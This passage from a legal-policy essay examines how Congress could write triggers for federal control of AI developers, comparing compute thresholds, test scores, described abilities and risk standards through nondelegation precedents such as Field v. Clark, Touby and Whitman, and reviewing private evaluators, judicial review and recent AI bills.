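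A federal trial court in California was less deferential about a parallel label, which rested on a different statute, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The California case also covered orders that every federal agency stop using the company's products and that defense contractors stop all business with it, including work unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's supporting record "slim". Judges will therefore sometimes examine the evidence for a national security claim, particularly when the government's orders go well beyond the risk it describes.

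The appeals ruling may not last. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive.

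If the ruling stands, a developer challenging a takeover should expect courts to defer somewhat to the president on whether its system is dangerous. A trigger as vague as "endangers national security" would then be hard to contest, because the president would need only reasonable support for a judgment that the statute barely defines. If Congress had limited what the president could order, the developer would have a better chance of challenging the order than the finding of danger.

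## Capability thresholds as triggers for federal control

If judges defer to the president on whether an AI system is dangerous, a developer has little to contest unless Congress has said what counts as dangerous. Congress could do that with a capability threshold, which would let the president use the takeover power once tests showed that a system could do something described in the statute. A compute threshold is instead based on the number of computing operations used to train a system, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger.

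Both are conditional legislation, in which Congress writes a rule that takes effect only when an official finds a particular fact. The Supreme Court has accepted such laws since 1813.

### A trade ban revived by proclamation

In March 1809, Congress banned imports from Britain and France, whose edicts interfered with neutral American shipping. The ban expired on May 1, 1810, and Congress passed a conditional replacement the same day. If either country stopped violating America's neutral commerce before March 3, 1811, the president was to proclaim it. If the other country did not also stop within three months of the proclamation, the old ban would revive against it.

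President James Madison proclaimed on November 2, 1810, that France had changed its edicts. Britain did not do the same, so the ban on British goods returned on February 2, 1811. The brig Aurora had left Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans after that date, and officials seized its cargo.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, the cargo owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer answered that Congress had only specified what evidence would prove a fact. Justice William Johnson resolved the issue in a couple of sentences, saying he saw no sufficient reason why Congress should not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally".

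The owner's lawyer also complained that nobody loading a ship in Liverpool in December could know whether the ban would be in force when the ship arrived in America. A developer could make a similar complaint about a capability threshold, because although it can count computing operations in advance, it cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested the model.

Findings of fact can also be wrong. In April 1809, Madison proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts, relying on an arrangement with a British envoy. The British government disavowed the arrangement, and he had to revoke the proclamation. A president could make a similar mistake by relying on a faulty AI test, so Congress should specify in a takeover statute what happens to the company if the government withdraws its finding.

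### Facts and opinions

The statute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Field v. Clark* (1892) required the president to use more judgment. He had to find that a country's own duties were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" before suspending its duty-free access for sugar, coffee and similar goods. A lawyer for the importers argued that anybody can check whether an event has happened, but deciding whether a tariff is fair takes wisdom, which Congress is supposed to supply.

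Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, accepted that the president would have to form a judgment. But he reasoned that once the president found the foreign duties unequal and unreasonable, the president had to act and could choose only how long the suspension would last. Justice Lucius Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Melville Fuller, thought the 1890 tariff went well beyond the 1810 law, in which Congress had defined the event and the president reported whether it had happened. The tariff asked the president for his opinion of another country's revenue policy.

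Lamar did not persuade the majority, but his distinction between fact and opinion is real. A developer's use of more than a certain number of operations is a fact even in his strict sense, while a judgment that a system "endangers national security" is an opinion. A system's ability to break into a defended computer network falls between the two, but closer to fact, because engineers can test it.

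Harlan also listed many earlier laws that had left similar findings to the executive. An 1866 law banned imports of cattle and hides but let the Treasury secretary lift the ban for any country whose animals would not tend to spread disease. That finding resembles an AI danger finding more than a judgment about tariffs does, because it required an official to assess a technical risk. However, it removed a restriction, whereas a finding under a takeover statute would impose one.

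### Designer drugs

The drug law that Justice Gorsuch praised in *Gundy* is the best modern model for a threshold that has to move quickly. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the government controls a drug by adding it to one of five lists, called schedules. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) describes a process that typically took six to twelve months. The attorney general had to get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary, who could block the listing. He also had to consider eight factors and go through public notice and a hearing.

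Drug makers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to a listed drug but a slightly different chemical structure. A developer could similarly exploit a compute threshold by stopping a training run just below it.

In 1984, Congress added the faster procedure that Gorsuch described, a temporary listing for drugs that pose an imminent hazard. The attorney general must weigh the pattern of abuse and the health risk, publish a notice 30 days ahead, and consider any comments from the health secretary. He must also make the findings that the act requires for each schedule. For the strictest, he must find that the drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. At the time of the case, a temporary listing lasted a year, plus six months if the permanent process had begun.

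Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were making a product known as Euphoria in a home laboratory when a temporary listing covered it. Their lawyers conceded that the statute contained an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must be more specific when breaking the resulting rule is a crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that the precedents were unclear on this question. She did not need to settle it because Congress had placed "multiple specific restrictions" on the attorney general, so the statute would pass even a stricter test.

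It would be dangerous to copy the drug law's ban on court review of temporary listings. O'Connor accepted the ban because a defendant could still challenge the listing at trial, and anyone affected could challenge the permanent listing that normally followed. The ban therefore only postponed a direct challenge, for up to 18 months. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed but wrote separately that the chance to challenge the listing at trial was essential to his vote.

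A developer under federal control might never face a trial where it could object, and it could lose most of its researchers and customers in 18 months. A takeover statute would be much safer if the company could go to court immediately.

### How much ozone is too much

Congress can also let an agency decide how much risk is acceptable. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and to review them every five years. In July 1997, the agency revised its standards for ozone and fine particles. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued.

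An appeals court agreed with the challengers that the EPA was exercising legislative power. Ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero, so the EPA had to choose a stopping point, and the court said the agency had no criterion for deciding "how much is too much". The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. The act also limited the EPA to a discrete set of pollutants and required it to rely on published criteria that reflected the latest science. Scalia thought this was enough, noting that in *Touby* the Court had not required Congress to say how imminent or how serious a hazard must be.

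The danger from AI is a matter of degree. A slightly better model makes an attack slightly easier, and engineers may find no natural point at which models become dangerous. Under *Whitman*, Congress could name the harm it wants to prevent and let an official set the threshold.

Scalia also ruled that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting its standards. This made the agency's task more definite, since it had only public health to consider. He noted that Justice Rehnquist, who thought the workplace-safety law in the benzene case was an invalid delegation, would have upheld a version that excluded costs. If Congress let the president weigh the danger of a model against economic growth and competition with China, the policy might be better, but a court would have more trouble telling whether he had followed the law.

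The Court upheld "imminent hazard" as a standard for banning a drug in *Touby* and "requisite" as a standard for limiting pollution in *Whitman*. The same words may not give enough guidance for a takeover, because neither law let officials manage a business and the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it grants more power.

### Five possible triggers

The table compares five ways to write the trigger. The risk standard comes from the drug law, and the presidential finding comes from the sample clause. The other examples are invented.

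| Trigger | Example | Guidance it gives | Fit to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "trained with more than 10^26 operations" | Very clear | Loose, and looser every year |
| Test score | "scores 95 percent or more on ARC-AGI-3" | Clear only if the law settles the test conditions | Depends on the test |
| Described ability | "can break into a defended network without human help" | Good, if Congress defines the main terms | Close |
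| Risk standard | "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" | Probably adequate with a list of required factors | Close, but easy to dispute |
| Presidential finding | "the President finds that a developer's AI system endangers national security" | Little | Depends on the president |

The triggers that are easiest to verify tend to be the least related to danger. A company can record how many operations it used to train a model, but that number does not measure what the model can do. An imminent hazard is what Congress should worry about, but experts could disagree about whether a model poses one.

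### A compute threshold after three years

Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with about that much computing have started to become dangerous. Suppose also that training efficiency doubles every year, so that developers need half as many operations each year to produce a model with the same abilities. The doubling is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real rate may be quite different. After *t* years, the same abilities take 10^26 divided by 2^*t* operations:

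| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the same abilities | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12.5% |

After three years, a developer needs only an eighth of the computing to train an equally capable model. If the price per operation has not changed, a training run that would have cost $80 million now costs $10 million. The resulting model is as dangerous as the ones Congress had in mind, but its training run falls far below the law's threshold. A developer that trained right up to the threshold of 10^26 operations could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 operations when the law passed.

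The problem remains if progress is slower. If efficiency improved by 50 percent a year, the same abilities would take about 3 × 10^25 operations after three years, still less than a third of the threshold.

The threshold can also cover models that create none of the dangers that worried Congress, as it could with a very large model trained to forecast the weather. Exceeding a compute threshold is a poor reason for the government to take over a company, but it is a sensible test for which developers must have their models tested, because companies know before they start training whether they will exceed it.

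### One model with two scores

Test scores reflect what a model does, which seems to make them a better measure, but they depend heavily on how testers set up the test. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems must work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, describes its two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, every model gets the same basic interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, a model can use memory features its developer designed, such as keeping its private reasoning between steps and condensing long histories.

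OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9 percent with the adapted setup and 62.7 percent with the standard one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal 2026) reports that the model reached that score only with the adapted setup.

If Congress let the president take over any developer whose model scored at least 95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify the test setup, the president could decide whether the law applied to OpenAI by choosing the setup. GPT-6 Astra reaches that score with the adapted setup but not with the standard one.

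The cutoff could also determine which companies the government may take over. ARC Prize's results table lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, both just below OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Of these three models, a threshold of 99.5 percent would cover only OpenAI's, 99 percent would add Google's, and 97 percent would cover all three. An official who already knew the scores could set the cutoff to spare a company he favored.

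Even within one setup, a model's score can vary widely. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. On the adapted setup, every score was between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The number of training operations was the same in every test, so a compute threshold would have applied equally in all twelve.

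Both setups can be justified. ARC Prize says the standard one compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had objected to the standard conditions after its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material matches how the company's models run in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

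If a law is meant to address danger, OpenAI has the better argument, because an attacker would use whichever setup worked best. OpenAI advertised the 99.9 percent result in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, because a high score attracts customers. But if a high score exposed the company to a takeover, it might not make the same argument, and its lawyers would have strong reason to prefer the 62.7 percent result.

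The government could argue that the test setup is a technical detail, like the formula for dividing refrigerant allowances in *IGas*. That argument might work if changing the setup moved a score by a point or two. It is much less convincing when the change is 37 points, as it was for GPT-6 Astra, and decides whether a company keeps its independence. Congress could address this without specifying any software by requiring testers to give the model the tools, memory and computing budget that a capable attacker could obtain.

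ARC-AGI-3 would be a strange choice for a real statute because it does not test anything dangerous. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It also plans to keep developing new tests as AI improves, so Congress would be writing into law a test that its makers expect to replace. Leading models already score so high that the test leaves little room to distinguish future ones.

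### Describing the ability itself

Congress could avoid depending on any particular test by describing the dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. The government could then prove its case with any sound evidence, and a developer could respond with its own tests.

Congress would need to word the description carefully. "Defended" might mean that the network has up-to-date security software, or that people are watching it and responding to intrusions. It is also unclear whether "without human help" would allow testers to give the model a stolen password. Congress should also say whether the developer's safeguards stay on during the tests. If the worry is that someone will steal the weights, testers should remove the safeguards, because a thief could probably do so too.

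The hardest detail to specify may be how often the model has to succeed. Suppose it breaks into a certain kind of network in 5 percent of attempts. A law that required success in half of all attempts would not cover it. But if each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). If the defenders notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, the chance stays at 5 percent. Congress could base the threshold on whether the model can succeed within a stated budget of time and money, so that repeated attempts within that budget would count.

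A statute that describes specific abilities still covers only the dangers Congress thought of. If a model proved unexpectedly good at manipulating financial markets, for example, a president could not act under a clause about computer networks. A risk standard would cover the new danger but lead to more argument about whether it was serious enough. Borrowing from the drug law, Congress could combine the two approaches by listing the abilities that normally trigger the statute and adding a temporary power for unlisted ones, with factors the president must consider, public notice and an expiry date.

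### Who updates the threshold, and how

Congress could fix the threshold in the statute and let nobody else change it. This is the safest choice under the nondelegation doctrine, since Congress has made the whole decision. But in the example above, where the threshold was fixed, a developer could after three years train the dangerous model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the law until Congress passed a new one.

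Congress could partly solve this by scheduling changes to the threshold in advance, as it did with the shrinking cap on refrigerants. A statute could, for example, halve the compute threshold every year. The president would have no discretion over the number, but the schedule would depend on a guess about technical progress. If efficiency tripled each year, the same abilities would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, less than a third of the reduced threshold. If efficiency improved more slowly than Congress expected, the law would gradually cover weaker models that Congress had not meant to include.

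Agency revision under statutory criteria is more flexible. Borrowing from the Clean Air Act, Congress could write:

> Each year the Secretary shall use published test results to set the threshold at the level requisite to cover systems that can carry out the attacks listed in this Act.

In the third year, the secretary could publish tests of models trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations and lower the threshold to that level if those models could carry out the attacks. A developer could challenge the tests or show that models of that size usually failed them. *Whitman* supports this arrangement, as does the Supreme Court's ruling in the phone-charge case, where the services could evolve because the criteria stayed the same. But a lower threshold would expose more companies to a takeover, so judges would probably examine the criteria more closely than for an ordinary technical update.

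Agencies also take time to revise a threshold. If efficiency doubles every year and a revision takes twelve months, the new threshold will be twice as high as it should be on the day it takes effect. With a 30-day procedure for temporary orders, like the one in the drug law, it would be only about 6 percent too high. The temporary order could apply while the agency finished the slower process.

The riskiest rule is one that lets the president change the threshold without limit. Suppose the statute set it at 10^26 operations "or any other level the President considers appropriate". A president who was angry with a small developer could learn that it had used 3 × 10^24 operations and lower the threshold to 2 × 10^24. The developer could not show that the president had broken the law, because the law would not specify the threshold's purpose. The original figure would limit the president no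 more than the $5 trillion cap on charges that Justice Kagan considered in the phone case. Promising to change the threshold only when engineers recommended it would not help, because in *Whitman* Justice Scalia rejected the idea that officials can fix an unconstitutional delegation by restraining themselves.

The difference between the last two rules depends on the criteria, not on the label "agency revision". If the secretary could set the threshold at whatever level "national security requires", he would have almost as much freedom as the president in this example.

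### After the trigger is met

In all these cases, Congress had settled much of what would happen after the finding. When Madison's proclamation took effect in 1811, the expired import ban came back on the same terms. In the 1890 tariff, Congress set a duty of three cents a pound on coffee and ten cents on tea, and made one duty on sugar rise by two-hundredths of a cent for each degree on a purity test. Once the attorney general listed a drug, the penalties in the Controlled Substances Act applied. The EPA had more freedom in setting the level of its air standards, but the Clean Air Act let the states decide first which pollution sources had to cut their emissions.

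These cases therefore do not support a statute with an exact trigger and unlimited control powers, such as this one:

> When a developer trains an AI system with more than 10^26 operations, the President may take control of the developer and direct its operations.

The trigger is specific, but the clause still lets the president decide what to order. The power-grid version discussed under Justice Gorsuch's test has the same defect.

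This clause gives judges less basis for limiting the president than the original sample clause does. The phrase "endangers national security" at least suggests a purpose, so a judge could try to limit the president to removing the danger. A count of operations doesn't identify a danger, so even if the clause allowed only "necessary" measures, a judge would have little basis for deciding which measures were necessary. Describing an ability works better here because it identifies the attack that the president's orders are meant to prevent.

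The government could find some support in *Field v. Clark*, where Congress had let the president suspend the tariff exemption for as long as he thought just. Harlan treated this as part of carrying out the policy Congress had chosen, and government lawyers could say the same of choosing which orders to give an AI company. But the president in *Field* was deciding how long a single, fully described measure should last, while the clause above would let the president choose the measures themselves.

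The trigger also affects how a takeover ends. If federal control ends only when the trigger no longer applies, a trigger based on training compute would never return the company to its owners, because a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations will always have done so, even if it later deletes the model. A capability trigger can stop applying, because the developer can retrain the model to remove the capability and ask for another test.

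## Who may decide that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model and decides that the model has crossed it. The people best able to do this often work for the company that built the model or for a private evaluator. Congress would want their help, but under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may advise the government but may not exercise governmental power over other people.

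The sample clause avoids that problem because the president makes the finding, but a court may be unable to check that finding.

### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress let part of the soft coal industry set labor terms for the rest. Producers of more than two-thirds of the country's annual tonnage, together with more than half the miners, could fix maximum hours for everyone. A company that refused to comply faced a penalty tax, and the government would not buy its coal.

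In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers regulate their own competitors, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Justice George Sutherland contrasted the producers with government officials, who are presumably disinterested, and relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

The government defended the law as conditional legislation, in which the triggering event was an agreement among enough producers and miners. Chief Justice Hughes rejected this argument in a separate opinion. He reasoned that if a private agreement counted as an event, Congress could let anyone make law by calling their orders events.

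In 1937 Congress passed another coal law, under which about twenty boards of producers proposed minimum prices according to standards in the statute. A federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), Justice William O. Douglas called the arrangement "unquestionably valid" because the commission set the prices and supervised the boards.

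That case also involved a threshold. The 1937 law covered bituminous coal but excluded lignite, which Congress defined by its moisture and a heating value below 7,600 British thermal units per pound. An Arkansas company said its coal was not bituminous. The commission held a hearing, let the company object to draft findings, and ruled against it a year after the company applied. Douglas held that Congress could let an agency determine whether a particular producer fell within the act.

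### The phone fund's administrator

*Consumers' Research* applied both coal cases to the private nonprofit that helps the FCC run the universal service fund. The nonprofit estimates the costs and revenues used to calculate the quarterly charge, so the challengers argued that a private company was setting the charge.

Justice Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, thought the nonprofit resembled the boards of 1940. The FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and reviews its decisions from scratch if anyone challenges them. The nonprofit may not make policy, and when a rule is unclear it must ask the FCC what to do.

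The challengers replied that the FCC approves the figures almost automatically. Kagan said this did not matter as long as the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A low rejection rate might only show that the two sides had settled their differences informally beforehand.

This helps the government with AI, because a department with few engineers would probably accept most of what its evaluators reported. It is also the weakest part of her reasoning, since an official who never disagrees provides little supervision. Justice Gorsuch noted in his dissent that most seats on the nonprofit's board go to industry representatives and groups that benefit from the fund.

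Kagan also refused to combine the two nondelegation doctrines. One concerns whether an agency is legislating and the other whether private parties are governing, so two arrangements that are each valid remain valid together. By the same logic, a takeover statute that lets the president give a developer any order he likes would be invalid even if it set careful rules for evaluators.

Justice Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule. She saw nothing in the Constitution's text that flatly bars private delegations, and cited scholarship that found little support for such a rule in history or precedent. No other justice joined her concurrence. Even if she is right, a developer could still argue that letting a competitor regulate it violates due process, as the Court held in Sutherland's 1936 opinion.

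### The horseracing cases

The doctrine's main current test is a 2020 law under which a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the law invalid because the FTC could not reject the authority's rules on policy grounds. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for instance, the FTC said it had no power to question the authority's view. After the ruling, Congress let the FTC change or cancel the rules, and the three appeals courts that have considered the revised rulemaking system have accepted it.

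Courts still disagree about the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which can investigate people, demand records, search property, impose fines and sue for injunctions. The FTC can review a fine only after the authority imposes it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. United States*, the Supreme Court told the Sixth Circuit on June 30, 2025, to reconsider its ruling in light of *Consumers' Research*. It sent back the Fifth and Eighth Circuit cases too. The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement system again that December, reasoning that the FTC reviews penalties afresh and can restrain investigations through its own rules.

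The Fifth Circuit struck the system down again on June 11, 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the mayor reviewing the fines later. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. He described a case in which the authority's investigators questioned a woman and searched her barn and her mother's car. She was fined $55,000 and banned for four years, and eventually settled. Duncan also thought the FTC could not use its rules to take over powers that Congress had given the authority.

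The law firm article *Off to the Races* (FBT Gibbons, 2026) reported in July that the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold and that the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had petitioned the Supreme Court on May 15 (docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). Lawyers for the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority completed their response on August 28 (*Certificate of Compliance*, 2026). If the Court takes the case, it could decide how early an official has to step in.

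### Four ways to use outside experts

Suppose a takeover statute covers any system that can carry out one of the attacks it lists. Congress could bring in outside experts in several ways, illustrated below with invented wording.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Advisory report | "The Secretary shall consider the evaluator's report and decide whether the system can carry out a listed attack." |
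| Binding report | "If the evaluator certifies that the system can carry out a listed attack, the President shall suspend access to it." |
| Developer's categories | "This Act covers any system in the highest risk category of the developer's safety policy, as revised from time to time." |
| Federal test | "The National Institute of Standards and Technology shall publish a test of whether a system can carry out a listed attack." |

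A private evaluator is safest in an advisory role, with the secretary making the decision, as the coal commission did. Congress should not let the evaluator's report take effect just because the secretary stays silent. Under FCC rules, the phone charge is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but by then the agency has already reviewed the figures and published the charge.

An evaluator may want access to the model's weights, internal records or the data center. If the statute let the evaluator demand that access directly, the Fifth Circuit might object even if the secretary made the final finding. The secretary could instead hire the evaluator to run the tests and order the developer to provide access.

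A binding report from a private evaluator would probably fail in court. The government could point out that an evaluator, unlike the coal producers, does not compete with the developer, and argue that Congress chose the consequence while the evaluator only reports a fact. But deciding what a model can do involves judgment about tools, time and the number of attempts, and Hughes's objection applies to a private judgment that automatically restricts someone else. The evaluator's independence may not be enough either, because Duncan rejected a claim that the horseracing authority's directors had improper financial interests, yet still held its enforcement powers invalid. The Sixth Circuit's approach would not help much if no official could review the report.

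Congress could safely allow the secretary to act only if the evaluator reported the danger and the secretary also found it. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection mandatory at a market only if two-thirds of voting growers approved. The Court saw this as Congress restricting its own regulation. An evaluator's veto would likewise limit the government's power over a developer, but it could also block a justified takeover.

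**A developer's own categories** are a convenient option because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish policies that rank dangerous abilities. Congress could copy one of those policies into law as it stood on a given date, and the words would then be Congress's own. But if the law adopted the policy "as revised from time to time", the developer could change what the law covers. Suppose its highest category covers models that succeed in at least 20 of 100 attempted attacks, and its new model succeeds in 40. The developer could raise the figure to 60 and remove the model from the law. If the statute applied one company's categories to the whole industry, that company could also lower the figure to 10 and bring in a rival's model that succeeds in 15. Giving a company that power over its competitors would be very close to the arrangement struck down in *Carter Coal*.

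The government's best precedent is *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), in which the Court let Congress adopt state criminal laws, including future ones, for federal land inside each state. But state legislatures are elected government bodies. A safer statute would require the secretary to approve each revision before it took effect.

**A federal test** run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology raises no private delegation problem, because the institute is part of the Commerce Department. A body's label does not settle whether it is private or federal, however. Under the standard Duncan applied, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, met that standard, but the horseracing authority did not.

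The ordinary nondelegation doctrine still applies when Congress delegates to a government body. A law that said only "publish a test for dangerous AI" would let the institute decide what danger means, while the version in the table specifies what it must measure. Giving the job to technical staff also would not fully separate it from the president. Justice Kavanaugh regards delegating to an executive official as in effect delegating to the president, who directs that official. Requiring the institute to publish the test in advance would at least make it harder to change the test for one company.

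### Why findings and a record help

When Congress requires a finding, an official must connect the decision to the standard Congress wrote, and a record shows how the official did so. In *City of Atlanta v. National Bituminous Coal Com'n* (1939), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the second coal law partly because the law prescribed a procedure for finding facts and basing decisions on them.

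One version of the clause requires that a system be able to shut down a regional power grid "without human help". If the record shows that testers gave the model a stolen password before every successful attempt, a judge can ask why that was not human help. The same record would be of little use to a judge applying the phrase "endangers national security". Findings therefore support a standard but cannot replace one, which is why the findings required for the poultry code in *Schechter* did not save it.

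The finding also has to come from someone whose decision a court can review. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh quoted a 1983 opinion saying that executive action under a statute is "always subject to check by the terms of the legislation that authorized it". Judicial review is much less certain when the president acts personally.

### When the president makes the finding

Under a 1990 law, the defense secretary and an independent commission recommended which military bases to close. The president could then approve or reject the whole list. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had not followed the law's procedures.

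In Dalton v. Specter (1994), the Supreme Court ruled against plaintiffs who had sued to stop a military base closure. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, does not cover the president. The plaintiffs could not use the Act to challenge the closure recommendations either, because the president was free to disregard them. Congress had also not limited his reasons for approving the list of closures, so a court had no limit to enforce. Chief Justice Rehnquist added that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

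Government lawyers would rely on *Dalton* to defend a takeover under the sample clause. They would argue that "may" and "the President finds" leave the decision to the president, and cite the 1919 telephone case, where the Court refused to ask whether conditions justified the seizure. The developer could answer that the clause sets a condition, unlike the base-closing law in *Dalton*. Rehnquist assumed in that case, without deciding, that courts can hear some claims that a president violated a statute. But "endangers national security" is so vague that a court might check only whether the president had made the finding.

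*Dalton* would not bar the developer from arguing in court that the clause is an unconstitutional delegation or that it does not authorize a particular order. The second argument was at issue in the tariff case, where the Court decided what IEEPA allowed without deciding whether the declared emergencies were real.

The decision creates a problem for drafters. If an evaluator advises the secretary, the secretary advises the president, and the president decides, the arrangement satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine. But the developer may be unable to challenge the evaluator's mistakes, because neither report is final and the president makes the last decision. Congress could avoid this by making the secretary's finding final and letting the president act only after it. A court could then set the finding aside if it was arbitrary or lacked support in the record. Congress could also expressly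 allow a suit over the president's own finding.

### Secret evidence

The government might want to keep its evidence secret, especially if the test tasks would teach outsiders how to attack a power grid. Judges can read classified material in private, but they would then hear only one side's explanation of it.

President Barack Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his findings. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The ruling did not give the company the classified evidence or let the court review the president's judgment about security.

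An unclassified summary could be useful to an AI developer if it were specific. The company's engineers could try to repeat a result such as "the model broke into nine of twenty test networks with its safeguards off," but they could not test a statement such as "intelligence indicates a serious risk." Congress could require the government to disclose the ability it tested and the test conditions, and let lawyers and experts with security clearances examine the rest.

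### A judge who decides first

In *Sunshine Anthracite*, Douglas wrote that the courts' work ends once an agency's findings "meet the statutory test", so a judge does not ask whether the findings are right. Similarly, in *Gray v. Powell*, the Supreme Court (1941) looked mainly for a fair hearing and a reasoned decision. Courts now interpret statutes for themselves, so a judge would decide what "without human help" means, but would still usually defer to an agency on how a model performed.

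Congress could instead require the government to persuade a judge before it acts. This choice matters most when the evidence is close. Suppose two sound tests of a model give opposite results and neither test is clearly better. A judge reviewing a secretary's decision would probably uphold it if the secretary gave a sensible reason for preferring one test. But if the government needed a judge's approval first, the judge would have to refuse the takeover because the government had not proved its case.

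Congress could probably let a court decide whether an AI system meets a stated danger test, as it did for strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Under that law, the president can ask a federal court to halt a strike that would "imperil the national health or safety". Truman passed over this procedure in 1952, but President Dwight Eisenhower used it against a steel strike in 1959. In *United Steelworkers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the law gave judges a job outside the judicial role. Anthropic's draft AI bill would likewise make the government go to court before blocking a model.

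The judge would still need a standard from Congress. If the judge had to decide only whether a takeover would be wise, the statute would give the policy decision to a court instead of the president. The remedy in the steel case was also limited to an order stopping the strike for no more than 80 days, whereas the sample clause sets no such limit.

Waiting for a hearing could be dangerous if an attack seemed close. Congress could let the secretary suspend access to the model for a few days while a judge considered the evidence, and require the suspension to end unless the judge extended it. Steps that are harder to reverse, such as copying the weights or dismissing the managers, should wait for the judge's decision.

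## How recent AI bills would fare

The AI bills that members of Congress have introduced so far would do little to help a president run an AI company, because they would regulate developers or prohibit certain systems rather than authorize a takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to public ownership. His plan would change who owns those companies, but it delegates less power than the others because Congress would order the transfer itself. The table compares his plan with two bills and a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated.

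| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Anthropic's draft (2026) | Sanders's stock plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Everyone, for the ban; developers using 10^25 operations or more, for the pause | Frontier developers | The largest AI companies |
| Trigger | The compute threshold | Superintelligence, a "precursor" trait or the compute threshold | Imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage | None |
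| Government's powers | Demand materials, test systems, propose options | Prohibit, pause, license and inspect | Block a model's release or use through a court | Own half the stock |
| Changes to the threshold | Congress must approve | The new department may adjust it | Figures written into the draft | Figure written into the plan |
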